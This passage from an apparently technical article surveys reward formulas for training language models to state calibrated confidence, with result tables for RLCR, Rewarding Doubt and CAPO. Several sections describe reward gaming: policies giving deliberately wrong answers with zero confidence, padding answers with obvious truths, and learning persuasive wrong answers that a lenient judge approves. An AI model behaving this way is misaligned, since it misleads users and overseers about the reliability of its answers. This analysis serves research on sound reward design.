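| HotpotQA | Correctness-only with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
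| Mathematics | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Correctness-only with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On familiar questions, the correctness-only reward lowered ECE only because accuracy rose. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives an average confidence on HotpotQA of about 93% for the base model and 100% for the ordinary policy. The ordinary policy's AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with it giving nearly every answer the same confidence. This policy did not state its confidence during training, so the reward raised its confidence indirectly. On new datasets, the HotpotQA policy's accuracy barely changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

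RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on familiar questions and made calibration much better everywhere. AUROC also improved, so the policy did more than lower all its confidences by the same amount. An ECE of 0.21 on new datasets is still a large error. When the policy gave several conflicting answers to a question from these datasets, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

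The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.09 when the RLCR policy skipped the analysis and 0.34 when the ordinary policy wrote one. Skipping the analysis also cut the RLCR policy's average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the ordinary policy's 92.

### A logarithmic reward for confidence alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a different proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one:

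reward = ln(q) for a right answer, ln(1 − q) for a wrong one

The average, p · ln(q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q), is again highest when q equals p. This rule penalizes false certainty far more heavily than the Brier penalty does. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.02 to the Brier penalty but 2.3 to the logarithmic one, which has no upper limit. The researchers therefore keep the confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. Their policy outputs its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.

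The reward includes no point for a correct answer, because training treats the policy's answer as fixed and reinforces only the confidence that follows it. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe of the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). PPO-M and PPO-C did much worse, with ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, though they use no known answers and so had less information to train on.

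The gains carried over unevenly to other datasets. After training on trivia, the policy's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed at about 0.29, but AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, so confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones even though its average level did not improve.

### When a wrong answer earns more

Training the answer and the confidence separately avoids rewarding deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a policy trains on both at once, with the Brier penalty, −(q − z)², as its only reward. An answer that is 50% likely to be right, given with 50% confidence, scores −0.25 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, the best possible score, so the policy can be perfectly calibrated while giving worthless answers.

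Tan, Lin and colleagues work out which formulas have this flaw in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, where f never falls as confidence rises and g never rises. Honest confidence is best if, for every p,

p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two rewards. The policy also has to gain by improving its answers. If it is honest, a small increase in p raises its average reward at the rate f(p) − g(p), because it earns the right-answer reward a little more often and the wrong-answer reward a little less often. This gap is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that

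f(0) ≥ g(0)

A right answer with no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer with no confidence.

| Reward | Right answer at 0% confidence | Wrong answer at 0% | Being wrong on purpose pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −1 | 0 | unless the policy is certain of its answer |
| 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 point, minus twice the Brier penalty | −1 | 0 | when the best answer is below 50% |
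| 1 point, plus the logarithmic reward | unlimited loss | 0 | when the best answer is below 65% |

RLCR passes narrowly and would fail if its penalty were doubled. The logarithmic reward fails with or without the extra point. Bani-Harouni and colleagues can use the logarithmic reward safely because the answer is already fixed, so their policy cannot gain by changing it.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with these rewards on four datasets. The next table gives accuracy by difficulty on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

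| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 point, minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 point, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point, plus the logarithmic reward | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative losses were largest on hard questions, as the formulas predict, because an honest attempt earns the least reward there. Some policies learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards that included a point for correctness drove accuracy to nearly zero. On another mathematics dataset, doubling the Brier penalty had almost no effect, even though the policy got only about a third of the hardest problems right. A flawed formula therefore creates an incentive to make deliberate errors,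 but the policy does not always learn to make them.

A developer who prefers the logarithmic reward can give it a small weight. With a weight of 1/ln(202), or about 0.19, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence above 1/203. Accuracy with this weight stayed close to that of the correctness-only policy. A wrong answer can still earn more than a right one at confidences below 1/203, but making 1/203 the minimum confidence would prevent this.

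Tan and colleagues also prove that safe formulas are closely connected to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose the policy states its confidence q, and an examiner then draws a threshold t at random. If q is above t, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t). Otherwise the score is 0. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t), the average score equals the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

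### Formulas that lean towards doubt or certainty

Two safe formulas can have the same best policy but penalize departures from it differently. Under RLCR, stating confidence 20 points too high or 20 points too low lowers the expected reward by the same amount, 0.04. Tan and colleagues compare RLCR with a hybrid formula that gives q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is 70%, stating 90% under the hybrid formula lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under this formula, a policy that cannot judge its chances exactly should therefore lean toward stating less confidence.

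They tested eight reward formulas, ordered from the most tolerant of overconfidence (the correctness-only reward) to the least (the hybrid). Across Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, less tolerant formulas generally produced lower average confidence relative to accuracy, as predicted. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses distorted the accuracy figures. Because all the prompts asked for stated confidence, this is unusually direct evidence that the choice of reward formula can raise or lower a model's confidence.

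The choice of formula can reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5 3B got 33% of the easy problems right with the hybrid formula, compared with 53% under the correctness-only reward, even though the hybrid passes both conditions. The proofs describe the best possible policy, but a formula can still make that policy harder to reach.

### Repairing token probabilities

A right-or-wrong reward can also distort the probabilities a policy assigns to its answers. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as the average log-probability of a response's tokens and compared right and wrong responses to the same question. As GRPO training raised accuracy, this confidence became a steadily less reliable way to distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

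They trace the decline to the way GRPO compares responses. For each pair of one right and one wrong response, the update pushes their log-probabilities apart with a strength that depends only on the rewards. It pushes just as hard when the policy already favours the right response as when it favours the wrong one. Their method, CAPO, multiplies the push by

σ(−gap/τ)

where the gap is the right response's lead in average log-probability and τ is a setting. If the wrong response leads by 2τ, the factor is 0.88, and if the right one leads by 2τ, it is 0.12. Training then concentrates on the pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. CAPO also ignores right responses that the reference model finds very improbable, since these may be lucky, and wrong ones that it finds very probable, since these may contain only a small slip.

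In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, CAPO improved the ranking of responses by up to 15% and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that GRPO left AUROC unchanged, but their AUROC compared answers across different questions, so the two findings don't conflict. CAPO corrects only the order of the responses, so its confidence values do not estimate the probability that a response is right.

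### Confidence values that the policy never tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes. Wang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 50% before calibration training, show why this habit persists. For a given answer, the push on each confidence value is

(probability of stating the value) × (its average reward − the policy's average reward)

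Suppose an answer is 40% likely to be right, and the policy states 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 40% in the other one. Under a Brier penalty, the push towards 40% is 0.003. It would be about 25 times as strong if the policy stated the two values equally often, so a policy that is almost always overconfident gets a weaker correction than one that is overconfident half the time.

After RLCR training, Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. To correct this, Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, right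 responses get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%. The training data contain equal numbers of examples for each target value, and the model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests, which resemble the training problems, and eight general ones.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | General: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
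|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| Rewarding Doubt after fine-tuning | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.870 | 45.6% | 0.189 | 0.739 |

Fine-tuning improved the results of both methods on every measure. Without it, RLCR had lower ECE on mathematics and Rewarding Doubt had lower ECE on general questions, so neither scoring rule is clearly better.

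### New subjects and long answers

All the versions in the table were worse calibrated on general questions than on mathematics. Other recent work also finds that trained confidence transfers poorly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR matched the best method's ECE on code after training on code, but lost that advantage when the researchers trained policies on code and tested them on mathematics, or the reverse. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate confidence model trained on mathematics outperformed reinforcement learning methods by a larger margin on factual questions than on mathematics.

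One possible reason is that the signs of a right answer differ between subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no signal in models' internal activations that carried over reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that what it calls oracle training loses its advantage over other methods on a new domain. A policy might then fall back on a more general clue, such as how consistently it gives the same answer, which would make it overconfident wherever it repeats the same mistake. These experiments do not establish that this happens.

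Long answers need confidence scored part by part. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. A policy that states 36% for the whole text is perfectly calibrated, but the reader cannot tell which claims to check. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that attaches a confidence to each sentence and gives each one a logarithmic reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on questions with several right answers, scoring each item separately, and lowered ECE from 0.532 to 0.106. Training on single-answer questions lowered it to 0.178 on the same test, so part of the skill transferred.

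Developers who score each claim separately must also choose how to combine the scores. If they add up RLCR rewards, every extra claim adds p² on average, so the policy can raise its reward by padding its answer with obvious truths. Under the logarithmic reward, every uncertain claim has a negative average score, so leaving it out raises the expected total. Averaging the scores avoids directly rewarding length, but a few obvious truths can still offset a doubtful claim's low score.

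### When the grader itself makes mistakes

All these formulas treat the grader's verdict z as the truth. If the grader approves a response with probability a, the average RLCR reward is a² − (q − a)². The policy maximizes this reward by choosing the answer the grader is most likely to approve and stating that probability as its confidence.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever their content. If a fraction p of the answers are right, the approval rate is 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p).

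| True chance of being right | Confidence the policy learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 100% | 95% |

The policy becomes most overconfident on the questions it knows least about. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the policy still picks the answer most likely to be right, and developers can recover the true probability as (a − 0.30)/0.65. They need some trusted labels to estimate the two rates.

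The damage is greater when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose a careful answer is right 60% of the time and approved 60% of the time, while a persuasive one is right only 20% of the time but approved 80% of the time. The persuasive answer earns an average reward of 0.64 and the careful one 0.36, so the policy learns to give the persuasive answer with 80% confidence. A calibration test that uses the same judge would not reveal the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that AI judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics.

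Simple automatic graders make mistakes too. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the HotpotQA answer key, so a correct answer worded differently counted as wrong. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted any answer with a word-overlap score above 0.5. "Paris, Texas" scores 0.67 against "Paris", so it would count as right. In both cases, the policy's confidence estimates its chance of passing the grader's test.

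Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a reward model could supply the correctness signal for their method, though they tested neither. A judge could also report a probability v instead of a verdict, which would make the RLCR reward v − (q − v)², where q is the policy's stated confidence. The policy would then earn the most reward by stating the judge's average probability for responses of that kind. If the judge gives 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time, the policy learns to state 90%. In ordinary training, a larger β or GRPO's rescaling can offset uniformly exaggerated scores, but neither would help here because the judge's probability is itself the target for the policy's stated confidence. Developers would have to recalibrate the judge before training.
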